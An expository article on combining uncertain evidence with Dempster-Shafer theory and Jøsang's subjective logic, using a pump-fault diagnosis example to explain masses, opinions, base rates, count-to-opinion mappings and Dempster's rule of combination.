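# Combining uncertain evidence from several sources with Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

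## What a belief mass and an opinion are

Dempster-Shafer theory is a mathematical method for representing uncertain evidence and combining it across sources. The American statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary probability requires a source to divide all of its belief among single answers, but Dempster-Shafer theory also lets a source assign part of its belief to a set of answers without choosing among them, or leave that part uncommitted. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist at the University of Oslo, later developed subjective logic, which divides belief in the same way and adds a base rate, the probability an answer would have before any evidence from the source.

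Suppose a factory pump has started to run badly and the maintenance team wants to know why. The team has a vibration sensor on the casing, a temperature sensor on the motor, and an operator who reports a grinding noise. They first ask whether the bearing is worn. The plant's log shows that the bearing was worn in 500 of the 1,000 earlier cases in which an operator reported this noise, so the operator's report gives a probability of 0.5. The temperature sensor's cable has come loose, so no reading has arrived. If the team must enter a probability for that sensor too, the obvious choice is again 0.5.

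The operator's 0.5 rests on a thousand logged cases, so one more would hardly change it. The repaired sensor's 0.5 rests on no evidence, so the first good reading should change it a lot. This difference matters most when the team merges its sources, because a weak contrary report should shift the sensor's figure much more than the operator's.

Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, draws the same contrast with a fair coin and a stranger in the street. An analyst can be very confident that the long-run chance of heads is 0.5. The same analyst might also put the chance that the stranger has some medical condition at 0.5 before any test, but only because the analyst knows nothing about the stranger's health. Taken at face value, the second 0.5 is misleading because it means that illness and health are exactly equally likely, and the analyst has no evidence for that.

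A statistician can distinguish these cases within probability theory by replacing the single number, which cannot separate them, with a distribution over the unknown probability. The distribution is narrow around 0.5 for the operator's report and flat for the dead sensor.

### Frame, mass, belief and plausibility

*Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering* (Denœux, 2026) defines the *frame*, written Θ, as the set of all possible answers to a question that has exactly one correct answer. Its full name is "frame of discernment". For the pump, let Θ = {bearing, shaft, motor}, meaning a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft or a failing motor. With this frame, the team assumes that there is only one fault and that it is on the list. If two faults could occur together, each combination would have to be listed as a separate answer. A fault that isn't listed can't receive any belief, however strong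 the evidence for it.

The frame must also be detailed enough for the evidence to bear on it. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) gives the example of a burglary. If one clue points to an inside job, the frame must distinguish insiders from outsiders. If another clue suggests that the burglar was tall, and an insider might have had a stool to stand on, the frame must also include whether the stool was there. Otherwise the frame cannot express how the clues interact.

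A source then distributes one unit of belief over the subsets of the frame. The *mass* m(A) is the share placed on exactly the set A and on no smaller set within it. Masses obey these conditions:

m(∅) = 0,  m(A) ≥ 0 for every A ⊆ Θ,  Σ m(A) = 1, summing over all A ⊆ Θ.

In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), Jøsang explained mass on a set of several answers as belief that one of them is true, with uncertainty about which one. Ordinary probability is the special case where all the mass is on single answers.

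A worn bearing and a misaligned shaft both shake the casing, so a good part of the belief mass from the vibration sensor goes to the pair {bearing, shaft} rather than to either fault alone. For example, the team might assign 0.3 to {bearing}, 0.4 to {bearing, shaft}, 0.1 to {motor} and the remaining 0.2, which represents "don't know", to the whole frame.

Two totals follow from any set of masses. *Belief* in A adds up the mass that lies wholly inside A, and *plausibility* adds up all the mass that overlaps A:

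Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

Plausibility also equals 1 − Bel(not A), since it excludes only the mass wholly outside A. For {bearing}, only the mass of 0.3 lies inside the set, so the belief is 0.3. The pair (mass 0.4) and the frame (mass 0.2) also overlap {bearing}, so the plausibility is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9. The other rows work the same way.

| Set of answers | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
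|---|---|---|---|
| {bearing} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| {shaft} | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| {motor} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| {bearing, shaft} | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| {bearing, motor} | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| {shaft, motor} | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Θ | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A probability table could not reproduce the row for {shaft}. Nothing in the reading specifically supports a misaligned shaft, so the belief is 0, but the plausibility is 0.6 because little counts against it. Beliefs also do not add up as probabilities do. The beliefs in {bearing} and {shaft} sum to 0.3, while the belief in {bearing, shaft} is 0.7.

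Belief and plausibility together distinguish the two cases of 0.5. On the yes/no question of whether the bearing is worn, the operator's report puts about half its mass on each answer, so belief and plausibility are both roughly 0.5. For the dead sensor, all the mass lies on the frame, so belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

Researchers disagree about whether each pair of numbers should be read as bounds on a true probability. Smets (2000) traced most of the confusion in the field to several different models sharing the name Dempster-Shafer theory.

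### Where the ideas came from

Dempster came to the subject through a problem in statistics. R. A. Fisher had argued that a statistical model can sometimes yield probabilities for an unknown parameter without the prior probabilities that Bayesian inference needs. His argument required continuous data, and in 1957 he suggested that intervals might be the right form of answer for discontinuous data such as counts. According to Shafer, Dempster developed this idea in a series of articles in the late 1960s. The best known of them, *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967), considers a mapping that can send a single point in one space to many points in another. It shows how such a mapping turns ordinary probabilities on the first space into upper and lower probabilities on the second.

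For example, a fair die has identical stickers covering faces 1 and 2. A roll has six outcomes, each with probability 1/6. If we see a 3, 4, 5 or 6, we know which face came up, but if we see a sticker, we know only that the face is in {1, 2}. Each outcome therefore maps to a set of possible answers. Adding the probabilities of the outcomes that map to each set gives a mass of 1/6 to each of {3}, {4}, {5} and {6}, and 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 to {1, 2}.

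The probability of an even number is between 1/3 and 2/3. Faces 4 and 6 certainly count, which gives a lower probability of 1/3. A sticker might be hiding the 2, so up to another 1/3 may count, which gives an upper probability of 2/3. Anyone who knows that the die is fair can say 1/2, but that uses knowledge of how often each face lies under a sticker. With most real evidence, there is no such knowledge.

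The same construction handles testimony. Suppose a mechanic reports a worn bearing, and the team judges the mechanic to be reliable with probability 0.8. "Reliable" maps to {bearing}, while "unreliable" maps to the whole frame Θ, because a careless mechanic may still be right by luck. The masses are therefore 0.8 on {bearing} and 0.2 on Θ, and belief in the other faults is 0, not 0.2. Shafer found this treatment of witnesses in the seventeenth-century work of the English bishop George Hooper.

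Shafer attended Dempster's course at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and spent that summer studying Dempster's articles. He soon became more interested in their calculus of belief than in their statistical methods, and wondered why the calculus should not apply to evidence of any kind. In his doctoral dissertation he renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and kept the word "probability" for objective chances. His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, grew out of a paper explaining a conjecture about weights of evidence. Readers largely ignored the conjecture, but engineers and artificial intelligence researchers took up the introductory chapters for their plain vocabulary of partial belief and ignorance. Shafer explains the success by saying, "My rules seemed newly made up; others could make up some more." Other researchers did add rules, which is one reason the field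 now has so many competing ones for combining evidence.

Jøsang came to subjective logic from computer security. In 1996, as a doctoral student visiting Queensland University of Technology, he needed a formal representation of trust and found no adequate model in the literature, so he developed his own. He published an early version of subjective logic in 1997, a fuller article in 2001 and a book in 2016.

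### Opinions

The basic object of subjective logic is the *opinion*. For a yes/no question about a statement x, an opinion has four parts, written (b, d, u, a). Here b is the belief mass in support of x being true, d is the belief mass in support of x being false, and u is the *uncertainty mass*, which supports neither. The *base rate* a is the probability of x in the absence of any committed belief. The first three always satisfy

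b + d + u = 1.

Shafer called d "doubt" in his book. Jøsang preferred "disbelief", arguing that "total doubt" is an odd way to describe being certain that something is false.

The *projected probability* reduces an opinion to a single number by giving x its share of the uncommitted mass, according to the base rate:

P(x) = b + a·u.

Jøsang (2013) works through the opinion (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6) in *Subjective Logic*, a draft with the same title as the later book. The opinion's projected probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

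With a base rate of 0.5, the operator's report about the pump becomes roughly (0.499, 0.499, 0.002, 0.5), and the dead sensor becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Both project to 0.5. Suppose the plant's records show that 60 per cent of pumps that run badly have a worn bearing, and the team uses 0.6 as the base rate. The projected probability rises to 0.6 for the dead sensor but stays at 0.50, to two decimal places, for the operator's report, because the base rate affects the result only in proportion to the mass that the evidence leaves uncommitted.

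The choice of base rate can strongly affect the projected probability when that mass is large. Jøsang describes a physician who knows nothing yet about a patient walking into a clinic. The physician's opinion about whether the patient has a particular infectious disease should have u = 1. With a default base rate of one half, the projected probability of infection would be 0.5, which is far too high for most diseases. Population statistics give a better base rate. For one-off events there may be no statistics, and an analyst has to use judgement or divide the base rate equally among the possible outcomes.

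An opinion with u = 1 is *vacuous*, and its projected probability is the base rate. An opinion with u = 0 is *dogmatic*, and its projected probability is b, whatever the base rate. Jøsang chose the word "dogmatic" because he thinks nobody can be totally certain about anything in the real world, so someone who can express uncertainty and still sets u to 0 is taking an extreme position. The word also has a technical justification, since opinions correspond to counted evidence and u reaches 0 only when the count is infinite. He does not call ordinary probabilities dogmatic, since they have no place to record uncertainty.

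For a question with several answers, an opinion assigns a belief mass to each answer, keeps a single uncertainty mass, and has a base rate for each answer, with the base rates summing to 1. The most general form also allows belief mass on sets of two or more answers, as long as the set is smaller than the whole frame. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, calls this general form a hyper-opinion, and calls belief mass on a set of several answers "vague". The projected probability of an answer x is then

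P(x) = Σ a(x|A) b(A) + a(x) u, summing over all non-empty sets A smaller than Θ,

where a(x|A) is the base rate of x divided by the total base rate of A if x belongs to A, and 0 if it does not. Each set's mass goes to the answers inside it, in proportion to their base rates.

In the vibration sensor example, the base rates are 0.6 for the bearing and 0.2 each for the shaft and the motor. Within {bearing, shaft}, the bearing has a relative base rate of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The bearing's projected probability is therefore 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.72. The shaft and the motor each have a projected probability of 0.14.

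A hyper-opinion is more general than an opinion that puts belief mass only on single answers, but it needs many more numbers as the number of answers, k, grows. The analyst can freely set 2^k + k − 3 numbers in a hyper-opinion, which is 8 for three answers and 1,031 for ten. The simpler opinion has only 2k − 1, or 19 for ten answers.

### How masses and opinions match

Every set of masses converts into the masses of an opinion, and back again, without loss. Jøsang states the match as

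m(A) = b(A) for every non-empty set A smaller than Θ,  m(Θ) = u.

So the vibration sensor's 0.2 on the frame becomes an uncertainty mass of 0.2, and the other masses carry over unchanged.

When the team narrows the question to "is it the bearing or not?", the 0.4 on {bearing, shaft} supports neither yes nor no. In the 2001 article, Jøsang counts such partly overlapping mass as uncertainty about the statement, so the yes/no opinion has b = 0.3, d = 0.1 and u = 0.6. The uncertainty has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 although the evidence is the same. To keep the projected probability at 0.72, the base rate must also change, from 0.6 to (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.70. This new base rate is an average over the uncommitted masses, whereas the 0.6 came from the plant's records.

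Two differences remain between the theories. The first is that masses come without base rates. To get a single probability for each answer, Dempster-Shafer theory traditionally divides each mass equally among the answers in its set. The result is called the *pignistic probability*. Subjective logic gives the same result when all the base rates are equal, but it also allows unequal ones. The 2001 article used only equal shares for the original frame and called them "relative atomicity", a term *Belief Calculus* replaces with "base rate". For the vibration sensor, equal division gives about 0.57 for the bearing, 0.27 for the shaft and 0.17 for the motor. With the plant's base rates, the shaft and motor are tied. If the team has time to check only one more part after the bearing, the base rates affect which part it checks.

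The two theories also differ in what mass on the whole frame means. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the frame is a set like any other, and an analyst may put mass on it for any reason, including a suspicion that the source is faulty. In subjective logic, nobody can hold belief in the frame, because nobody could observe that "one of the listed answers is true" and count it as evidence. Jøsang interprets the mass on the frame, called uncertainty mass, as missing evidence.

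Suppose a sensor has ten thousand readings behind it and a 20 per cent chance of a bad cable. An analyst using masses might reasonably put 0.2 on the frame. If the analyst copies that figure into an opinion as u = 0.2, it corresponds, under the standard conversion, to a total of only eight observations. Whether that suits the sensor depends on what the opinion is for, but an analyst who moves between the notations should know that the matching numbers hide this difference.

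### The steps of the task

In either notation, the work of combining evidence from several sources runs in this order:

1. State the question and write down the frame.
2. Turn each source's evidence into masses or an opinion, including how much to leave uncommitted.
3. Combine the sources, using a rule that fits how they relate to one another.
4. Correct for sources that are unreliable, that draw on the same evidence or that conflict. Some of these corrections have to happen before the combination, so in practice an analyst goes back and forth between steps 3 and 4.
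5. Decide what to do on the basis of the fused belief.

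## Turning each source's evidence into masses

### Choosing the frame

The pump's frame allows for only one fault, which is wrong if a misaligned shaft has gradually worn out the bearing. The team could reword the question as "Which fault started the trouble?" This is usually less work than listing every combination of faults. Three faults, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and those eight combinations have 255 non-empty subsets that could receive mass.

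Two answers need to be separate only if the evidence requires it or the decision depends on the difference. If no sensor can tell a worn inner ring from a worn outer ring, and the repair is the same for both, there is no point in splitting {bearing}. Splitting an answer can even do harm, because it can change the base rates of the others. When nothing better is known, Jøsang gives each of k answers a default base rate of 1/k, so a worn bearing starts at 1/3 on the frame {bearing, shaft, motor}. If the team splits motor faults into electrical and mechanical ones, the bearing drops to 1/4, although nobody has learned anything about the bearing. If the base rates come from the plant's records instead, the two kinds of motor fault share the motor's 0.2 and the bearing's base rate stays the same.

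An unlisted answer is harder to notice. Suppose the actual fault is cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form in the liquid and collapse against the impeller. Cavitation also shakes the casing, so the vibration sensor's mass goes to {bearing, shaft}, and further readings strengthen the wrong conclusion. The team can guard against this by adding "other" to the frame. The sensor's mass of 0.2 on the whole frame then covers "other" too, so "other" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2. The team should also recheck the 0.4 on {bearing, shaft}. If an unlisted fault could produce the same vibration, that mass belongs on {bearing, shaft, other}, and the plausibility of "other" rises to 0.6. However, few sources can give positive evidence for "other", and its base rate is a guess unless the log records faults that were missing from earlier lists.

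Smets preferred to leave the frame open. His transferable belief model allows mass on the empty set, and m(∅) can express the belief that none of the listed answers is true. Requiring m(∅) = 0 amounts to assuming a closed frame. Mass on the empty set mostly appears when two sources support sets of answers that don't overlap. An analyst with a closed frame discards that mass and rescales the rest, while one with an open frame keeps it as a sign that the list may be incomplete, although a broken sensor can produce the same mass.

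Subjective logic has no open frame. Jøsang does not allow belief mass on the empty set or the whole frame, because neither is a possible observation. A team that works with opinions and doubts that its list of possibilities is complete therefore has to add "other" to the list.

### From counts to an opinion

Counted observations convert into an opinion by a simple formula. Let r be the number of observations in favour of a statement x, s the number against it, and W a constant called the *prior weight*, usually 2. Jøsang's mapping is

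b = r / (r + s + W),  d = s / (r + s + W),  u = W / (r + s + W).

Suppose the vibration sensor has given its present reading ten times before, and the bearing turned out to be worn in eight of those cases. Then r = 8 and s = 2, so b = 8/12 = 0.667, d = 2/12 = 0.167 and u = 2/12 = 0.167. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.75. This is lower than the raw fraction of 0.8 because W acts like two extra observations, divided between yes and no according to the base rate.

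The same numbers also define a *Beta distribution*, a standard curve that statisticians use to describe what they know about an unknown probability p. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1), where

α = r + W·a,  β = s + W·(1 − a).

The mean of the distribution is α / (α + β). In the example α = 9 and β = 3, so the mean is 9/12 = 0.75, the same as the projected probability. The two always agree, since

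(r + W·a) / (r + s + W) = r / (r + s + W) + a·W / (r + s + W) = b + a·u.

For the same proportion of favourable observations, a larger count also gives a narrower Beta distribution. With 8 favourable observations out of 10, its standard deviation is about 0.12. With 80 out of 100, the opinion becomes (0.784, 0.196, 0.020, 0.5) and the standard deviation falls to about 0.04.

To derive this mapping, Jøsang required the two means to agree, belief to grow with favourable evidence, and uncertainty to shrink as the total evidence grows. Dezert, Tchamova, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Can We Trust Subjective Logic for Information Fusion?*, dispute the link between opinions and Beta distributions as part of a wider criticism of the foundations of subjective logic. Simple algebra shows that the two means are equal for any counts. It is less clear that an opinion based on someone's judgement, without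 counts, should be read as a Beta distribution.

The uncertainty mass u depends only on the number of observations. Five for and five against give the same u = 0.167 as eight for and two against, although they conflict much more. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, distinguish "vacuity", a lack of evidence, from "dissonance", belief divided between competing answers. Since u measures only vacuity, a team that looks at u alone will miss dissonance.

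Old observations may deserve less weight than new ones. If the pump was overhauled after the ten readings, the team might count each reading as half an observation. The counts then become 4 and 1, and u rises from 0.167 to 2/7 = 0.286.

### Several answers and vague observations

For a frame with several answers, the formulas keep the same form:

b(x) = r(x) / (W + Σ r),  u = W / (W + Σ r),

where Σ r is the total number of observations. The matching curve is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to several probabilities that sum to 1. It has one parameter for each answer, α(x) = r(x) + W·a(x). *CUBICS* (2026) uses this mapping to build opinions from evidence counts for safety-relevant machine-learning components.

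Jøsang illustrates the mapping with an urn of balls with three different markings. An observer draws eight balls with replacement and sees the first marking six times and each of the others once. With W = 2 and equal base rates, the belief masses are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, u is 0.2, and the projected probability of the first marking is 0.667. If the observer then merges the other two markings into "not the first", the counts are 6 and 2, the base rates are 1/3 and 2/3, and the probability is still 0.667. If the observer reset the base rates to 1/2 each after merging, the probability would change to 0.7. This mistake is easy to make in software that fills in default base rates.

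Some observations only narrow down the possible answers. In another of Jøsang's examples, a sensor sorts eggs by mutation but cannot always tell the mutations apart. Out of 100 eggs, it identifies 20 as the third mutation and 80 as "first or second". The same formula gives a belief mass of 20/102 = 0.196 to the third mutation, 80/102 = 0.784 to the pair, and u = 0.020. Although u is small because there is plenty of evidence, belief in the first mutation alone is 0. The corresponding distribution over the three mutations is no longer an ordinary Dirichlet and requires numerical integration. The projected probabilities still need only arithmetic, and with equal base rates they are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

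### How heavy the prior should be

The value W = 2 is a convention. For a yes/no question with a base rate of 0.5, it sets α = β = 1 before any evidence arrives. The Beta distribution is then flat, with every value of p equally likely. A flat distribution over k answers requires W = k. On large frames, W = 2 and W = k give very different results.

Jøsang considers a frame of 100 answers where an observer has seen one outcome 100 times and no others. With W = 100, the projected probability of that outcome is only 101/200, or about 0.5. With W = 2 it is about 0.98, which is much closer to what most people would expect. But with W = 2, the first observation raises the probability of the observed answer from 0.01 to 1.02/3 = 0.34. That increase would be reasonable for a machine that nearly always fails in the same way, but too large for an urn that might hold balls of a hundred colours.

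In *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022) let W change with the evidence. W starts at k, which makes the distribution flat when there are no observations, and falls quickly towards a constant, typically 2, as observations come in. For a yes/no question, W stays at 2. Analysts who use this scheme should store the counts along with the masses, because they can no longer assume a value for W when converting an opinion back into observations.

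The choice also matters for neural networks trained to output evidence, where W is usually set to the number of classes. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) argues for making W adjustable. At W = 0, only the proportions of evidence affect the projected probability, so 8 against 2 gives the same result as 800 against 200. A large W limits the network's confidence. With ten classes, equal base rates and 10 units of evidence that all favour one class, the projected probability of that class is 0.55 at W = 10 and 0.85 at W = 2.

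A team should use the same value of W for all its sources. An uncertainty mass of 0.2 corresponds to 8 observations when W = 2 and to 40 when W = 10, so mixing the two values would give some sources five times the weight of others.

### Evidence that does not come as counts

**A classifier's error table.** Suppose a program classifies a pump's fault from a sound recording. Its developers tested it on 110 pumps with known faults. It output "bearing" for 40 of the 50 pumps with worn bearings, 8 of the 40 with misaligned shafts and 2 of the 20 with failing motors. It now outputs "bearing" for the team's pump.

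The quickest method treats the 50 tests in which the program answered "bearing" as observations. With W = 2, the belief masses are 40/52 = 0.77 for the bearing, 0.15 for the shaft and 0.04 for the motor, which leaves u = 0.04. But these figures depend on how many pumps of each kind the developers happened to test. If they had tested 400 misaligned shafts instead of 40, the same program would have answered "bearing" for about 80 of them, and the shaft would have the largest belief mass.

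The team can avoid this by asking how often the program answers "bearing" under each fault. The rates are 0.8 for a worn bearing, 0.2 for a misaligned shaft and 0.1 for a failing motor. Shafer's 1976 book gives a way to turn such rates into masses. Each fault's plausibility is proportional to its rate, and the fault with the highest rate has a plausibility of 1, so the plausibilities here are 1, 0.25 and 0.125. To reproduce them with nested sets, the team puts 0.75 on {bearing}, 0.125 on {bearing, shaft} and 0.125 on the whole frame. The mix of faults in the test no longer affects the result, and the team can supply its own base rates later. But this method treats the rates as exact, even though the rate for a failing motor comes from only 20 pumps.

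**Distance to labelled examples.** In 1995 Denœux proposed a version of the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a new case by looking at the most similar past cases. In his evidential version, each of the nearest examples acts as a separate source. An example with fault q at distance δ from the new case gives

m({q}) = c · exp(−γδ²),  m(Θ) = 1 − m({q}).

The constant c is slightly below 1, often 0.95, and γ controls how quickly an example loses influence with distance. With c = 0.95 and γ = 1, an example at distance 0.5 assigns a mass of 0.74 to its labelled fault, while one at distance 2 assigns only 0.02. Dempster's rule then combines the masses from the examples. If a recording resembles nothing in the library, almost all the mass stays on the whole frame, whereas an ordinary vote among the neighbours would still produce a fault diagnosis.

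**An expert's verbal judgement.** People find it easier to say that something is "likely, but I'm not very sure" than to state masses. Jøsang suggests a grid with nine degrees of likelihood and five of certainty, and maps each cell to a range of opinions. The team has to agree on the numbers beforehand. If "likely" means a projected probability of 0.75 and "not very sure" means u = 0.3, then with a base rate of 0.6

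b = 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.57,  d = 1 − 0.57 − 0.3 = 0.13.

Some combinations of probability, uncertainty and base rate are impossible because they require a negative mass. Suppose an expert calls a fault "unlikely" (0.25) and is very unsure (u = 0.7). A base rate of 1/3 gives b = 0.02, but a base rate of 2/3 gives a negative b. Someone who knows almost nothing about the case should stay near the base rate, so the team should ask the expert what the low estimate is based on. The expert may have evidence that the stated uncertainty leaves out, or may have a different base rate in mind.

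Experts also rule faults out. If an expert says "I'm fairly sure it isn't the motor", the team should assign the mass to the set {bearing, shaft}. Splitting it between the two faults would attribute to the expert an opinion about each one that they didn't give.

The four methods rest on different assumptions, and the team needs to check the relevant ones for each source:

| Input | What has to hold | Typical way it fails |
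|---|---|---|
| Counted observations | Each observation adds new information, and conditions have not changed | A sensor takes a thousand readings in one second, and the software counts all of them |
| Classifier's error table | The program makes errors in the field at the same rates as in testing | The field pumps are older or noisier than the test pumps |
| Distance to examples | Similar cases have the same answer, and the labels are right | The distance gives weight to features that have nothing to do with the fault |
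| Verbal judgement | The expert and the team attach the same numbers to the words | "Likely" means 0.6 to one person and 0.9 to another |

### Questions about a single case

The team can use ten earlier readings to estimate how often this reading goes with a worn bearing, but even an exact frequency would not settle whether this particular pump's bearing is worn. A small u is therefore right for the frequency but can look too confident as an opinion about this pump.

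For such one-off questions, Jøsang defines *uncertainty maximisation*, which moves as much belief mass as possible into u without changing any answer's projected probability. The analyst divides each answer's projected probability P(x) by its base rate a(x) and takes the smallest ratio as the new u. Each answer's new belief mass is then P(x) − a(x)·u.

For example, the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167, 0.5) projects to 0.75 for "worn" and 0.25 for "not worn". The ratios are 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the new u is the smaller one, 0.5. The new belief is 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new disbelief is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. The result, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5), still projects to 0.75 but now corresponds to only two observations, both favourable.

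The operation discards most of the information about how much evidence there was. With 800 favourable cases out of 1,000, the maximised u is 0.40, not far below the 0.5 that came from ten cases. The operator's report, with its thousand logged cases split evenly, loses even more. At a base rate of 0.5 it becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.5), the same opinion as the dead sensor's. For the single pump this makes some sense, because a noise that leaves the probability at the base rate gives no information about this bearing. With the plant's base rate of 0.6, the report becomes (0, 0.17, 0.83, 0.6), which is weak evidence against a worn bearing. That is also reasonable, since bearings are worn in 60 per cent of badly running pumps but only 50 per cent of those that make this noise.

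If the team maximised uncertainty before fusing its sources, a weak new report could outweigh evidence from a thousand cases. Jøsang maximises uncertainty after fusion. In his example, witnesses confidently contradict each other about whether Oswald shot Kennedy. Adding up their evidence produces an opinion with little uncertainty, even though the testimony is inconclusive. Maximisation then turns much of that conflicting belief into uncertainty.

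### Errors to look for before combining

Using a confidence score as a mass is a common mistake. Many classifiers output scores that sum to 1 over the single answers, which leaves no mass for "don't know". The team can catch this by feeding the classifier a recording from an unplugged microphone. If it still returns 0.9 for some fault, the score doesn't measure evidence. A better approach is to check how often the classifier is right when it gives a particular score. If it was right in 150 of 200 test cases with a score near 0.9, the count formula gives b = 0.74, d = 0.25 and u = 0.01 for the statement that its answer is correct. As with the error table, this assumes that the test cases resemble those in the field.

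Setting u = 0 by hand is more damaging, because it implies an infinite amount of evidence. Under Jøsang's cumulative fusion, which adds up the evidence of independent sources, a single opinion with u = 0 makes every source with u above 0 irrelevant. Converting such an opinion back into counts means dividing by zero, so software may produce an error or an infinite value. If it does not, the analyst can add a strong contrary source and check whether the result changes. An expert who says "certain" usually means something like one error in a hundred cases, so the team should ask for the expert's estimated error rate.

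A team can also enter a prior as evidence by mistake. Suppose the plant's 60 per cent comes from 600 worn bearings among 1,000 badly running pumps, and an engineer enters those records as r = 600 and s = 400 for the temperature sensor with the loose cable. The sensor then has the opinion (0.599, 0.399, 0.002, 0.6), as if it had taken a thousand readings. Doing the same for all three sources would count the plant's records three times. The team can check for this error by removing all of a source's readings and confirming that u = 1.

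*MERIT* (2024), a system that stages liver fibrosis from medical images, is designed to keep base rates separate from evidence. Its base rates are the shares of each stage in the training set, and its evidence comes only from the image. At a hospital with a different mix of patients, users can replace the base rates with an estimate of the new mix without changing the evidence.

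## Combining two sources with Dempster's rule

Once every source has masses on the same frame, the team can merge them. Dempster's rule is the original way to do this and still the usual one. It takes one set from each source, multiplies the two masses and assigns the product to the answers that both sets contain. After going through every pair of sets, it discards the products whose sets have no answer in common and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. For any non-empty set A,

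m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), summing over all B and C with B ∩ C = A,

K = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summing over all B and C with B ∩ C = ∅.

K is the *conflict* between the two sources. *FNBT* (2025) describes K = 0 as consistency and K = 1 as total conflict, and limits the rule to K below 1. Some authors instead use the letter K for the rescaling factor 1/(1 − K), so it helps to check which one a program reports. In subjective logic, the same rule is called "constraint fusion".

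### The rule on three answers

Let a stand for a worn bearing, b for a misaligned shaft and c for a failing motor, so that Θ = {a, b, c}. Suppose the team has three new reports on the pump. Source 1, an oil sample containing metal particles, puts 0.6 on {a} and 0.4 on Θ. Source 2, a tripped vibration switch, puts 0.7 on {a, b} and 0.3 on Θ. Source 3, a laser alignment gauge, puts 0.5 on {b} and 0.5 on Θ.

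Each cell of this table shows the intersection of two sets and the product of their masses.

| | Source 2: {a, b}, 0.7 | Source 2: Θ, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source 1: {a}, 0.6** | {a}, 0.42 | {a}, 0.18 |
| **Source 1: Θ, 0.4** | {a, b}, 0.28 | Θ, 0.12 |

Two cells contain {a}, so its mass is 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6. The set {a, b} gets 0.28 and Θ gets 0.12. No cell is empty, so K = 0 and no rescaling is needed. Belief in a worn bearing is still 0.6, the same as from the oil sample alone, because the vibration switch cannot distinguish a bearing from a shaft. The switch does reduce the motor's plausibility from 0.4 to 0.12.

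The team now combines this result with the alignment gauge.

| | Source 3: {b}, 0.5 | Source 3: Θ, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **{a}, 0.6** | ∅, 0.30 | {a}, 0.30 |
| **{a, b}, 0.28** | {b}, 0.14 | {a, b}, 0.14 |
| **Θ, 0.12** | {b}, 0.06 | Θ, 0.06 |

This time one cell is empty, because the fault cannot be both the bearing and the shaft, and that cell's product gives K = 0.3. The other products sum to 0.7. Dividing each by 0.7 gives masses of 0.429 on {a}, 0.286 on {b}, 0.200 on {a, b} and 0.086 on Θ. The team can then calculate belief and plausibility from these masses in the usual way.

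| Set | Belief, sources 1 and 2 | Plausibility, sources 1 and 2 | Belief, all three | Plausibility, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| {b} | 0 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| {c} | 0 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.086 |
| {a, b} | 0.880 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 1.000 |

The evidence from the gauge weakens the case for the bearing, strengthens the case for the shaft, and makes the motor slightly less plausible.

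### How the rule behaves

Rescaling keeps the ratios between the surviving masses. {a} and {b} had masses of 0.30 and 0.20 before the division, and they are still in the ratio 3 to 2 afterwards. But the final masses no longer show that the sources disagreed. A single source could have assigned the same four numbers, so software should store K with the result. When K is large, the rule can put nearly all the mass on an answer that every source considered unlikely, as in an example by Lotfi Zadeh.

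The order of combination does not affect the result. Multiplication and intersection give the same answer in any order, and rescaling can wait until the end since it divides every mass by the same number. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (2025) writes the rule for any number of sources as one formula, which multiplies the masses of one set from each source and intersects those sets. The K of each step does depend on the order. If the team combines the oil sample with the gauge first, K is 0.3 in the first step and 0 in the second. The product of the (1 − K) values is 0.7 in any order, so that is the figure to log.

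A source with all its mass on Θ changes nothing, because B ∩ Θ = B and the multiplier is 1. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, notes that only this vacuous mass has that property. A dead sensor therefore does no harm if the team puts all its mass on Θ. If the team instead puts 1/3 on each answer, combining it with sources 1 and 2 gives 0.66 on {a}, 0.26 on {b} and 0.08 on {c}. The shaft then has a belief of 0.26 although no evidence specifically supports it, and no mass remains on "don't know".

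When two sources agree, Dempster's rule increases belief in the set they support. If each puts 0.6 on {a} and 0.4 on Θ, the combination leaves 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 on Θ, so {a} gets 0.84. Hooper's rule for two witnesses who testify to the same event gives the same figure. Shafer defined the "weight of evidence" for a source of this kind as −log(1 − p), where p is its mass on the supported set, because these weights add when sources agree. The same arithmetic makes the rule unsafe for repeated evidence. If a program reads the oil report five times and treats each reading as a new source, belief in {a} rises from 0.6 to 0.99.

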